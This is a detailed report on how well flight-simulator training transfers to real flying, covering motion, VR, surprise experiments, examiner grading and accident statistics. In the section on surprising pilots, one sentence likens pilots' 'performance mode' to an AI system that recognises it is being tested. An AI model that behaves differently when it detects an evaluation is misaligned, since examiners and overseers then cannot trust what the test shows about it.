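In a quasi-transfer experiment, trainees take the final test in a simulator instead of the aircraft. It may be a better simulator than the one used for training, or the same one with a feature such as motion switched back on. Neal and colleagues found 26 transfer studies of aeroplane training published from 2004 to 2018, and 16 of them were quasi-transfer studies.

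For emergencies, the main reason is safety. Testing in a real airliner whether simulator practice helps with an engine failure just after V1 would mean cutting power to an engine during take-off, and the control group would face this without having rehearsed it. Even if an ethics committee agreed, the aircraft, fuel and crew would make each trial expensive.

A simulator also lets the experimenter give every pilot the same gust at the same point in the approach. Real weather would add random variation that might mask a small effect.

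However, the experiment then tests only whether practice carries over from one simulator to another. Whether it carries over to the aircraft depends on how well the second simulator matches the aircraft, and the two simulators may share an error. For example, if both made it too easy to stop on ice, a pilot who had learned to brake late would still do well in the final test.

### Does the simulator have to move?

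According to a theory from 1901, skills transfer best when training and work share the same essential elements. Pilots feel an aircraft move, so by this reasoning they should train in a simulator that moves. *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* (Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of movement. When a pilot starts a turn, the movement confirms the pilot's action, which the instruments and outside view usually show too. When an engine fails or a gust hits, the movement is a warning that the inner ear may detect before the pilot looks at the right instrument. If simulator motion helps at all, it should help with disturbances like these.

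There are also reasons to doubt that platform motion helps much. The inner ear gets used to a long turn and then gives a false sensation when the wings level, so instructors teach pilots to trust their instruments over their bodies. A platform on legs can't sustain an acceleration long enough to reproduce that illusion. People are also bad at judging simulator motion. In one experiment, when the platform was still, airline pilots with a clear outside view reported feeling movement more than 70 per cent of the time. *The Effect of Simulator Platform Motion on Pilot Training Transfer* (Vaden, 2002) describes another experiment, in which the simulator sometimes banked the wrong way. None of the trainees noticed anything odd, even when the researchers asked.

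Meta-analyses of simulator motion have disagreed, partly because of their methods. Vaden describes one from 1987 that compared 45 studies and found much higher transfer ratios for simulators that moved. But it did not adjust for the amount of training, which alone can change the ratio, as the Illinois figures show. In 1990 the team that did the military meta-analysis pooled five direct comparisons and found a small advantage for training without motion. This result came largely from one study of 50 trainees on a patrol aircraft.

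In a 2005 meta-analysis of seven studies, Vaden and Hall found a small benefit from motion (*d* = 0.16). If that figure were exact, the average pilot trained with motion would outperform about 56 per cent of pilots trained without it. With so few studies, the effect was not statistically significant.

De Winter, Dodou and Mulder published a larger meta-analysis in 2012, covering 24 studies. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, who had seen the results before publication, reported these effects of training with motion:

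| Type of experiment, task or pilot | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|
| Final test in a real aircraft | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Final test in a simulator with the same motion as in training | 1.19 |
| Ordinary manoeuvres in aeroplanes | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Correcting disturbances in aeroplanes | 0.84 |
| Helicopter tasks | 0.86 |
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |

The published paper, as quoted in AVweb's *Simulator Training*, found "no evidence that simulator motion improves flight performance in real aircraft". But it concluded that motion seems important for people with no flying experience who are learning to handle disturbances or unstable aircraft.

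One plausible explanation for the gap between 0.10 in the aircraft and 1.19 in the simulator is that simulator tests exaggerate the value of motion. Pilots who train and take the test on the same platform have practised with its particular pushes and tilts, including the false ones. Vaden describes an experiment with 90 qualified pilots that supports this explanation. Pilots without motion made more errors in the simulator but flew just as well as the others in the aircraft.

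The tasks may also have differed. Researchers can fail an engine at take-off in a simulator but rarely in the air, so tests in aircraft may have left out situations where motion helps. The pooled figures don't show which explanation matters more. They also combine experiments from the 1960s onwards, and a student looking at a crude display may have needed motion cues that a modern display makes unnecessary.

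### The experiments with airline pilots

The Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory, ran four quasi-transfer experiments for the FAA that are more directly relevant to airline training. In three of them, two groups practised in the same full flight simulator, one with the motion on and the other with it off. Both groups then took the test with the motion on. The researchers chose manoeuvres that should depend on motion, such as engine failures on take-off and landings on one engine in shifting winds.

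The first group of volunteers were regional airline captains, who flew a Level C turboprop simulator. In the final test, after an engine failure just past V1, the captains who had trained without motion kept the nose steadier than those who had trained with it, but the difference was less than half a degree per second, too little to affect their heading.

The researchers wondered whether the simulator's sideways motion had been too weak, so for the next experiment NASA helped them modify a Level D Boeing 747 simulator to make that motion stronger. Experienced pilots who trained with motion reacted to the engine failure 0.3 seconds sooner than those who trained without it, but the difference disappeared when everyone had motion in the test. The pilots who had trained without motion could use it as a warning straight away. Pilots new to the Boeing 717 showed much the same pattern.

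The last experiment compared a full flight simulator with a cheaper device that has an equally wide outside view and a seat that moves up and down. Sparko, Bürki-Cohen and Go, in *Transfer of Training from a Full-Flight Simulator*, analysed data from 40 pilots with fewer than 500 flying hours, 20 trained in each device. Everyone then took the test in the full flight simulator. After an engine failure just past V1, the two groups controlled the aircraft's direction equally well and had improved by about the same amount since training.

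Bürki-Cohen and colleagues reject the charge that a quasi-transfer design hid the benefits of motion, because such designs showed the largest effects in the 2012 meta-analysis. Their reply is fair, since the test should, if anything, have favoured the pilots who had trained with motion.

But failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. With 20 pilots in each group, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 0.9 or more. The pilots in the last experiment usually took the test the day after training, so the experiment could not show how well the skill lasted. The simulator used in place of the aircraft also couldn't reproduce the long accelerations that disorient pilots in flight.

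Ian Strachan of the Royal Aeronautical Society objected to letting experienced pilots take their regular checks without motion, arguing that they have accidents too and should have the best available training aids. But this assumes that motion makes a training aid better, which is what the experiments were designed to test. A better reason for caution is that motion costs little compared with an accident, and there is too little evidence to rule out a benefit in some rare case. Still, airlines might do more good by spending the money on extra practice in cheaper devices. For airliner pilots, the experiments give some support to doing that for part of the training.

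The case for keeping a realistic outside view is stronger than the case for keeping motion. Walker, in *The Impact of Training Context on Performance in Simulator Based Aviation Training*, found that pilots with a more realistic view flew every manoeuvre better in some respects. A moving seat made no significant difference in 13 of 18 comparisons, improved performance in one and worsened it in four. Walker measured performance only in the simulator, so these results don't show how the pilots would have flown in an aircraft.

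Badly timed simulator motion may be worse than no motion. AVweb cites experiments from 1979 and 2008 in which weakened or severely delayed motion could impair later performance where the real aircraft moved differently.

Helicopters are less stable than airliners, and the 2012 meta-analysis found a large benefit from motion for helicopter tasks. When the Army asked what its helicopter simulators needed, the US Army Research Institute rejected the general belief that a simulator must replicate the aircraft to train people well. These findings are compatible because a task may need motion without needing every other feature of the aircraft. EASA's task-to-tool method is based on the same reasoning.

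### Virtual-reality trainers

A VR headset can provide a wide outside view for far less money than a full flight simulator, but there is still little research on how well skills learned in VR transfer to the aircraft. *Extended reality (xR) flight simulators as an adjunct to traditional flight training* (Ross and Gilbey, 2023) found 18 studies of VR or mixed-reality flight training and classed only one as a true experiment. *Virtual Reality Flight Simulation* (Somerville, Lynar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier effect sizes ranging from −1.67, which would mean the training did serious harm, to +1.82.

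Somerville and colleagues used data from a laboratory course at an Australian university. In the test, students alternated 30 seconds of straight and level flight with 30 seconds of turning, in a simulated Cessna on an ordinary flat screen. The researchers measured the share of time each student stayed within the official limits for a private pilot, such as 150 feet of height and 10 knots of speed. Sixty students took the test before practising in VR, and 46 others took it afterwards. The students who had practised did much better, with an effect size of 0.946 (Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* adjusted for small samples).

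The university would not allow unequal teaching, so every student received the VR practice and the researchers could vary only its timing. The experiment therefore compares VR practice with no practice, and doesn't show whether a headset works better than the same practice on a flat screen. The final test used the same software and controls as the training, which made transfer easier than it would be to a real Cessna.

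*Enhancing Pilot 'Mission' Projection Through a Virtual Reality Flight Simulator (2026)* reports a similar experiment with 41 students. They flew parallel to a runway by eye, aiming to finish level with its threshold. Students who had already practised in VR stayed within the limits for longer (*g* = 0.875) and finished closer to the target (*g* = 0.661). The two gains did not differ significantly, though the second might have been larger if headsets were especially good for teaching spatial judgement. Students who arrived early got the VR practice first, so the group that did well may also have been better organised.

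For airline pilots, the evidence mainly concerns cockpit procedures. *The effectiveness of using virtual reality training environments for procedural training (2025)* reports that people who learned airliner procedures in VR performed them as well as those who had traditional training. As with a fixed device, learning a checklist well in VR is not evidence that someone could learn to land an airliner there.

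### Everyday flying and emergencies

Researchers can test in the aircraft whether simulator practice helps with everyday flying. Students make many landings and turns, which instructors can score, and researchers can count the hours each student needs. These experiments justify confidence that simulator practice helps people learn ordinary manoeuvres. But an hour in the simulator doesn't replace a fixed amount of flying time, because the benefit depends on the task, the teaching and the practice a student has already had.

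The evidence is less direct that a simulator can replace all the flying in an experienced pilot's conversion to a new airliner. Most experiments in real aircraft used light or military aeroplanes, and the simulator usually replaced only part of the flying. Sparko and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which six pilots earned a turboprop type rating after training only in the device with moving seats. The pilots and instructors called the change to the aircraft seamless. This is useful experience from a real aircraft, but the trial had no control group, and the opinions of six pilots and their instructors can't show how often such training would fail.

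It would be hard to measure how much simulator training helps pilots handle emergencies, even with a very large experiment in ordinary service. Suppose that one pilot in a hundred meets a particular emergency each year, and that simulator training cuts the share who mishandle it from 40 to 20 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 80 emergencies in each group, trained and untrained. They would have to follow about 8,000 pilots in each group for a year and let the untrained ones carry passengers. No responsible airline would agree to withhold training that it believed could save lives.

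Quasi-transfer experiments avoid this problem by creating the emergency in a simulator, but the pilots have usually just rehearsed it. The Volpe pilots practised engine failures and were then tested on them. Their results are good evidence about how well pilots steer an aircraft after a failure they expect, but not about how well they notice an unexpected one months later.

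## How pilots trained for known emergencies handle unexpected ones

Pilots know before a simulator check that something will go wrong. Because the regulations list the manoeuvres, they often also know what it will be and have rehearsed the response. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* reports that pilots in a simulated take-off quickly interpret the slightest oddity in the aircraft's behaviour as an engine failure. On a real runway, the cause could also be a burst tyre or a gust, and the pilot may have made hundreds of consecutive take-offs without a problem.

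To handle a real emergency, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a procedure and carry it out. A predictable check tests the last step thoroughly but barely tests the first three. Line-oriented training restores some of the missing steps, but the crew still knows that the flight is an exercise.

### Best and usual performance

Psychologists distinguish between the best people can do when tested and what they usually do. Airlines generally tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft isn't at the right speed and rate of descent by a set height. Nearly any pilot will do so with an examiner watching. The same pilot, late and tired on the last flight of the day, may decide that the approach is close enough and continue. The check accurately showed that the pilot could follow the rule, but the airline also needs to know whether the pilot follows it on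 ordinary flights.

A check is still useful, because a pilot who can't control the aircraft after an engine failure they expected is unlikely to manage one that comes without warning. Passing is weaker evidence of how a pilot will perform in airline service, where a capable pilot can still make mistakes through surprise or habit. Researchers can study surprise in a simulator if they can hide what is coming, but an airline has to look at ordinary flights to learn about habits.

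### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

In 2013, Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published the best-known experiment on surprise. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about their work, pilots in several fatal crashes had failed to apply skills they had learned in training. The researchers tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on three emergencies that crews routinely practise: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced these emergencies both in the form familiar from training and in unexpected forms.

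The researchers measured response times, height lost, errors and the share of successful recoveries, among other things. When the event was a surprise, pilots responded more slowly and followed the procedures less correctly, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*. Since these were standard training events, it is hard to attribute the difference to pilots never having learned what to do.

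Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) noted in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that Casner's team had not reported checking whether the unexpected events in this experiment surprised the pilots. Landman's team included this check in its own experiment. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, flew a research simulator in the Netherlands whose flight model extended beyond the stall. After a briefing on the recovery procedure, they practised recovering from eight upsets, repeating the last one, a stall at low height, until they got it right.

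Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator silently trimmed the nose up. In the expected version, the researchers told the pilot that the stall would come at a landmark. In the surprise version, they said that the upset exercises were over and that the pilot would now judge some illusions of motion. Just as the stall began, they asked the pilot to look down and read a sickness scale beside the throttles. Half the pilots flew the surprise version first.

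The researchers scored the recoveries on four points taken from the FAA's procedure:

| What the pilot should do | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle before moving the other controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push the nose down before rolling hard to level the wings | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push for long enough, and pull up gently enough, to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
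| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Pilots did an average of 2.3 of the four things when they expected the stall and only one when it surprised them. No pilot did better when surprised. The average time to the first control movement rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, and the average height lost rose from 1,508 to 1,693 feet. The deception worked, as pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10, compared with 1.4 for the expected stall.

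Surprise may not explain all of the slower response, because the researchers had also drawn the pilots' eyes away from the instruments. The order of the pilots' actions is better evidence of the effect of surprise, since a pilot who has looked up and recognised a stall should still know to push the nose down before rolling. The distraction may have affected the order too, because a later response gave one wing more time to drop, and pilots in a steeply banked aircraft are tempted to level the wings first.

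Surprise made the pilots fly worse, but all 20 recovered without losing a dangerous amount of height or flying dangerously fast. Many missed steps even when they knew what was coming. Landman and colleagues could not rule out that pilots fully trained in the procedure would be resistant to surprise. Casner's results make that less likely, because the pilots in his study faced events that airlines practise regularly.

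### Why surprise does harm

Researchers distinguish surprise from startle. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they find, and it can build up slowly. Startle is the body's quick defensive reaction to something sudden or threatening, such as a loud bang. A study commissioned by EASA warns that a pilot experiencing either may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

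In *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, Landman (2019) attributes much of the trouble to a mismatch between events and the pilot's "frame", a mental picture of the present situation that guides where they look and what they do. When events stop fitting the frame, pilots have to find another before they can choose a sensible action, which takes effort during an emergency. In the 2017 experiment, one pilot described having a different "mental image" of the task and having to switch.

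An experiment supports this explanation. Researchers misled participants about which way the aircraft was leaning and then asked them to level the wings. Some misread the instrument that shows the horizon and moved the controls the wrong way, too quickly for panic to be the cause. The error occurred in both a simulator and a real aircraft, so the artificial setting alone does not explain it.

Startle itself does some harm. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, published in 2026, measured how quickly pilots responded to sounds while handling simulated emergencies. More severe startle was associated with slower responses. But the emergencies that startled pilots most did not consistently slow them most, probably because some required more work or hand-flying than others. Reducing startle would therefore remove only part of the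 difficulty.

### Practising with less warning

If predictable practice leaves pilots unprepared for surprise, less predictable practice might help. Landman describes an experiment, first published in 2018, that tested this on 20 airline pilots in a simulated light twin-engined aeroplane that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot practised 14 runs in about half an hour, with an engine failing on take-off or on the approach, or the rudder failing.

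Ten pilots practised in the conventional way. An instructor told them what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated each exercise several times before moving on. When the other ten began each new exercise, they knew only that something would fail. They did the exercises in mixed order, and the wind and the side and timing of the failure changed from run to run.

In the final test, the right engine slowly lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both faults but never together, and nobody had shown them how to land with both. At low speed, the working engine would swing and roll the aircraft harder than the remaining controls could resist, so a pilot had to keep the speed up or use little power.

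Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air. Some of them added power as the aircraft began to roll, which made the roll worse. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002), but the groups were small, and the assignment wasn't fully random because the researchers moved three pilots to balance experience.

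During practice, the varied group had taken longer to identify the failures. An instructor judging by practice alone would have thought the predictable course was working better. The extra time probably helped the varied group, since those pilots had to work out for themselves what had failed.

The experiment also included an unexpected fault unrelated to the practice, an airspeed indicator that gradually began to read too low. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify it and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice had taught pilots to understand unequal engine power, but it did not clearly make them better at handling surprises in general. With about ten pilots in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest general benefit.

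Airlines cannot rehearse every emergency. In a review for the FAA, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that automation has multiplied the states an aircraft can be in, so no set of "if this, then that" checklists can cover them all. As automation handles more of the common problems, those left to the crew are likely to be rarer and odder. Airlines can vary the known failures in training, but that won't necessarily prepare a crew for one that nobody has thought of.

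A general routine for surprises might cover more situations than training for specific emergencies. Landman tested a four-step checklist in which pilots relaxed for a moment, called out the basic flight readings, outlined the problem and made a plan. Twelve pilots trained with the checklist and twelve without it, then all flew four startling scenarios. The checklist group planned ahead significantly better, but their immediate responses were worse, apparently because they began the checklist when they should have been flying the aircraft.

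An airline taught pilots a simpler response to feeling overwhelmed, which was to turn their head slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to their colleague. Very few did so in the simulator session that followed, and those who gave feedback had a low opinion of the method. The airline had explained and practised it less thoroughly than Landman's team had the checklist, so the poor results may be due more to hurried teaching than to the method.

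### Can a simulator surprise a pilot?

Anyone who volunteers for a simulator experiment expects something to happen in it, so Landman's team needed an elaborate cover story. It included a questionnaire about disorientation, which served mainly to make the false second half of the session believable. All 20 pilots said afterwards that they had not expected an upset at that point. Some said that believing a new phase had begun took them out of "performance mode", a good term for pilots' state of mind during checks. An AI system that recognises a test may pose a similar problem for examiners.

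Even so, the 2017 experiment may understate the effect of surprise, for two reasons. The pilots had only just practised stalls, and an airline pilot who last practised one in training a year ago would be less ready. A simulator also can't put anyone in danger. Heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute whether or not the pilot expected the stall, and reported anxiety hardly differed, so the results show little about how pilots act when they fear for their lives.

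Other features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. Each pilot flew alone, whereas an airliner has a second pilot who might see the stall coming or correct a mistake. The stall also began just as the pilot looked away. The experiment is good evidence that expectation changes how pilots fly, but its figures don't show how often airline crews will mishandle a real stall.

It is also difficult to surprise the same pilots repeatedly. The researchers excluded pilots who had taken part in similar experiments, and if an airline included a surprise in every training session, its crews would soon expect one. They still wouldn't know what the surprise would be, however, and the experiment on varied practice suggests that this uncertainty is useful in itself.

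Reports from real flights avoid the artificial setting of a simulator. In *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) surveyed airline pilots about whether and how they used a startle management method in normal operations. They also interviewed ten pilots for *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*. Such accounts can show whether pilots remember a method and find it practical, but not whether it improved the outcome, because a pilot doesn't know how the same flight would have gone without it.

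### How far examiners agree

A less predictable check still needs someone to grade it. In *An Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues showed 28 instructors and evaluators at Delta Air Lines the same 25-minute video of a crew in a simulator. The crew had an engine failure just after V1, broke off an approach on one engine, and tried again with limited fuel and a tailwind. The graders marked which of 29 things the crew had done. According to the people who designed the marking sheet, the crew had done 23 and omitted six.

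On average, an evaluator agreed with the designers on 79.6 per cent of the items, with individual scores from 52 to 97 per cent. Someone who ticked every box without watching the video would have scored almost the same, 79.3 per cent (23 out of 29). The average correlation between two evaluators' marks, which is not inflated by the large share of boxes that should be ticked, was only 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

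The evaluators credited the crew with an omitted action 32 per cent of the time, and they failed to credit 17 per cent of the actions that the crew had performed. For two of the three parts of the flight, their overall grades ranged from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 4 (above average), so whether a crew passed could have depended on which evaluator graded them.

Some of this disagreement came from the marking sheet, which was new to the evaluators and had a few badly worded items. But each evaluator's overall grades mostly matched their own ticks on the sheet, and Goldsmith and colleagues thought the evaluators might really have disagreed about how well the crew flew. Long experience as an evaluator made no difference. Marking might be worse in a real session, because the evaluator has to run the simulator while watching the crew.

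The problem seems to persist. In Halldale's *Are Your Instructors Aligned?*, Frank Steiner of conavitra describes a study in which 2,600 instructors watched a scenario and only 67.7 per cent identified that the pilot needed more training. His company sells analysis of instructors' grading, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the result is in line with Delta's. Asking examiners to give reasons may not solve the problem. In *Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?*, three pairs of captains assessed two videos, and captains sometimes gave the same or similar reasons for different verdicts.

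Agreement between examiners also depends on what they are grading. Gontar and Hoermann (2015) found that raters were more consistent when judging a crew's social skills than its thinking, and when the crew was busy. *Reliability of CRM Evaluations* reports that examiners could grade some teamwork skills as reliably as technical flying. Responses to surprise may be harder to grade consistently, because working out what has gone wrong is mostly thinking, and even a good examiner may see little of it from behind the pilot's seat.

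### Do simulator grades predict line flying?

Inconsistent grades limit how well a check can predict anything. When Gontar and Hoermann compared repeated ratings, the average correlation was about 0.6. In test theory, a measure that correlates with its own repeat at *r* can't be expected to correlate with anything else at more than √*r*. Check grades therefore can't be expected to correlate with line flying at more than about 0.77, even if line flying were measured perfectly. If the measure of line flying were only as consistent as the grades, the limit would be about 0.6. The actual correlation could be much lower. In the 2004 instrument-flying experiment described earlier, pilots' results on one check did not predict their results on the next.

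Airlines cannot easily find the true correlation between simulator grades and flying performance from their own records. Pilots who fail a check are kept from flying passengers, so the flight records include few weak pilots to compare with the strong ones. Because emergencies are rare, the comparison would mostly show whether grades predict routine flying, which isn't what most of the check tests. A weak correlation therefore wouldn't prove that the check had failed to remove dangerous pilots.

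Averaging grades from several examiners would help, since their errors would partly cancel out. Examiners can also compare their grades for the same video and discuss why they differ, as Goldsmith and colleagues planned to have Delta's evaluators do. This can bring the grades closer, but examiners who agree may all be wrong about what matters in the air.

### Training built on evidence from operations

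The FAA's Advanced Qualification Program lets an airline replace the standard list of training and checks with its own programme. In return, the airline must set explicit performance objectives, collect data on how crews perform and keep using those data to test the programme. Poor grading therefore undermines the programme as well as individual checks, which is why Delta's evaluators were watching that video.

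Evidence-based training, which the International Air Transport Association (IATA) helped develop between 2008 and 2013, applies a similar idea to the regular training of qualified pilots. Airlines use operational safety data to choose what crews practise, and instructors assess broad competencies, such as decision-making, that apply to many emergencies. ICAO's guidance recommends varying the type and timing of events. According to Halldale's June 2026 report *Competency-Based Training Faces New Demands As Its Scope Expands*, ICAO's framework prescribes the competencies more closely than the American programme but is less strict about final assessments, data collection and reporting. IATA also complains that some regulations contain more than one definition of "competency", which is unlikely to help examiners agree.

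The experiments on surprise support the reasoning behind both programmes, but they tested short practice sessions, not a whole airline's training. The FAA, which approves the training, told Halldale that its programme saves time and keeps skills up to date. Confirming this would require comparing similar crews under the old and new systems. A fair comparison is difficult because airlines choose whether to join, and those that do may already be better at training.

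The new training could also turn back into the old. Michael Varney, who helped devise evidence-based training, argues in Halldale's *Preparing Pilots for Pressure* (June 2026) that many programmes have drifted from helping pilots develop towards assessing them. Varney now runs a company that advises airlines on such programmes, but his concern fits the experiment on varied practice, in which pilots learned more from exercises that made them look slower. If every session counts towards a grade, instructors and crews have reason to prefer exercises that go smoothly.

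### Watching ordinary flights

To learn how crews usually fly, many airlines put trained observers in the cockpit's spare seat on normal flights. The observers note the problems crews meet, the mistakes they make and whether they catch them. Unlike a line check, the observation has no consequences for the pilots, and the airline removes their names from the results. Crews therefore have much less reason to fly more carefully than usual, though some still will with a stranger behind them.

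Flight-data monitoring needs no observer in the cockpit. The aircraft records its speed, height, controls and engine settings on every flight, and software picks out events such as a hard landing or an approach flown too fast. Pilots know about the recorder, but few people can stay on their best behaviour for hundreds of flights. The recordings don't show why the aircraft flew as it did, such as whether a crew failed to notice a high speed or noticed and decided to continue. An observer might hear the crew discuss it.

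Airlines usually restrict who can connect the recordings to named pilots, because crews would resist a system that could be used to punish them. This protection makes the data more reliable and complete, but it also makes it harder for researchers to match pilots' simulator grades with their flying.

An airline can still use the recordings to test its training as a whole. If they show that crews often continue hurried approaches at a particular airport, instructors can add an unannounced late runway change and a tailwind to the next simulator session. The airline can then check whether hurried approaches become rarer at that airport, compared with airports the training did not cover. This directly measures how well the training transfers to usual performance, without denying any pilot emergency training. The method relies on hurried approaches being common, so it would not work for rare events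 such as engine failures on take-off.

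## Accident statistics before and after simulators replaced training flights

Simulators remove the danger of practising emergencies in a real aircraft, and they may also make pilots safer when they later carry passengers. Accident figures give much clearer evidence of the first effect than of the second.

### Crashes on training flights

In the early years of jet airliners, the average pilot trained for 15 to 16 hours in the jet itself, according to Time magazine. Each hour cost $1,300, and about a quarter of pilots failed their first test. Pilots practiced stalls and engine failures, with an instructor deliberately creating the emergency. When the FAA proposed replacing these flights with simulator sessions, it counted 67 training accidents at US airlines since 1962, six of them fatal.

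One of the worst training accidents happened at New Orleans on the night of 30 March 1967, when a Delta Air Lines crew was practising a landing with two of a DC-8's four engines out. *Aircraft Accident Report* (1967), from the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, describes what happened. The trainee was a captain with nearly 17,000 flying hours, but only 15 in a DC-8. Delta's manual told pilots to keep at least 155 knots until they were sure of reaching the runway. The instructor lowered the landing flaps too early, which added drag. The trainee did not add enough power to compensate and instead raised the nose.

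Power came on in the two right-hand engines at about 136 knots. The aircraft swung and rolled to the left, hit power lines while banked about 60 degrees, and crashed into houses and a motel less than a minute after the flaps went down. All six people aboard and 13 on the ground died.

Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The NTSB blamed both pilots' handling and the instructor's supervision. Investigators thought the instructor might have been slower to take control because the two men were equal in rank and on their fifth night flight together. The trainee was also short of sleep after two days of classes and night flying.

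Some pilots in Landman's experiment on varied practice lost control in much the same way, but nobody was hurt because they were in a simulator. US captains can now also use a simulator for that part of their check, a landing with half the engines out.

Cost was also a reason for the change. In the training magazine article *Fly the Safe Skies*, Condon dates the overhaul of airline training to 1966, when a rise in accidents and the cost of fuel were making practice in the aircraft prohibitively expensive.

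Boeing's annual statistics on large Western-built jets show roughly how accident numbers changed. They group training flights with test, ferry and demonstration flights. The first two rows below come from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001), and the last comes from the 2026 edition. The 1959–1990 figures were found by subtraction.

| Period | Accidents on training, test, ferry and demonstration flights | Per year | Share of all accidents |
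|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1990 | 87 | 2.7 | 9.8% |
| 1991–2000 | 15 | 1.5 | 3.8% |
| 2016–2025 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3% |

Accidents in this group fell much faster than other accidents, so a general improvement in flying safety probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Part of the decline in the group's share of accidents comes from growth in passenger traffic, but its yearly count also fell, even as airlines had more pilots to train over those decades. The figures don't separate out accidents on training flights, and test and ferry flights may have become safer for other reasons.

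The claim that simulators reduced crashes in training is well supported because the explanation is simple. US airlines still flew about 39,000 hours of training in large jets in 1979, and each hour moved to a simulator removed the risk of a crash during that hour. Some risk remains because beginners in Europe still practise landings in the real aircraft.

The direct effect is also small compared with total deaths in airline accidents. From 1959 to 2025, this group of flights accounted for 42 of the 645 fatal accidents in Boeing's count, but only 190 of the 30,434 deaths on board, or 0.6 per cent, because most of these aircraft carried only a crew. For passengers, it matters far more whether simulator training changes how pilots fly on ordinary flights.

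### How rare fatal accidents have become

Fatal airline accidents are now so rare that the rate for a single year depends heavily on what the statistician includes. Boeing, Airbus (*A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, 2026), IATA (2026) and ICAO (*Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*) all published figures for 2025.

| Source | Flights covered | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Fatal accidents per million flights |
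|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Western-built jets over 27 tonnes, including training flights | 3 | 0.09 |
| Airbus | Western-built jets with more than 40 seats, excluding training flights | 3 | 0.09 |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights by aeroplanes over 5.7 tonnes | 4 | 0.11 |
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops of at least 5.7 tonnes | 8 | 0.21 |

Boeing and Airbus leave out the year's deadliest crash, Air India Flight 171, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined its cause.

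Accident rates are more informative over longer periods. IATA's figures show one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a fall from 0.29 to 0.18 per million. A comparison of Boeing's 2001 and 2026 editions gives about 1.3 fatal accidents per million jet flights from 1959 to 2000 and about 0.26 from 2001 to 2025. These Boeing rates are approximate because the company revises its older figures.

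Loss of control in flight is the type of accident most closely related to how pilots handle an aircraft. In Boeing's figures for 2016–2025, it accounts for 6 of 31 fatal accidents (19 per cent) but 428 of 1,115 deaths on board (38 per cent). Figures for a single year are unreliable. IATA recorded no such accidents in 2025, while ICAO classed nearly a third of that year's fatal accidents in its high-risk categories as loss of control.

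### Did simulators cause the fall?

The website AirlineRatings calls today's safety record "a direct result of advances in flight simulation". It cites a fall in crashes from 60 per million departures in the early 1960s to one per million.

The timing fits this claim poorly. According to Boeing, fatal accident rates improved dramatically in the first decade of the jet age. Most simulators of that period had no outside view, and pilots still learned to land in the jet itself, so simulators could not yet replace much of the flying. Simulator practice in procedures and instrument flying may still have helped.

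The later improvement is hard to attribute to simulators because much else changed in the same period. The FAA let airlines do more training in simulators during the 1970s, and in 1974 it also required US airlines to fit ground-proximity warnings, which alert a crew that is about to fly into terrain. NASA began running a confidential system for reporting incidents in 1976. Around 1980, airliners appeared with electronic displays and computers that managed navigation, and airlines began to train crews to share information and question each other's decisions. Collision warnings followed in the early 1990s, and engines became more reliable throughout the period. Comparing accident rates before and after 1980 therefore cannot separate the effect of simulators from the effects of these other changes.

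Airbus explains the improvement mainly by technology and safety culture, though it also mentions training and regulation. It sorts jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average rate of fatal accidents for each:

| Generation | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Early autopilots, dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
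| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4, from 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within its flight envelope | 0.04 |

The averages for the first two generations come from earlier decades, so they also reflect the training, airports and air traffic control of the time. Generations 3 and 4 are easier to compare because both are flying now, with crews who train in simulators. Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91 per cent lower in generation 4 than in generation 3. The new computers were meant to prevent this kind of accident, so they probably explain some of the difference.

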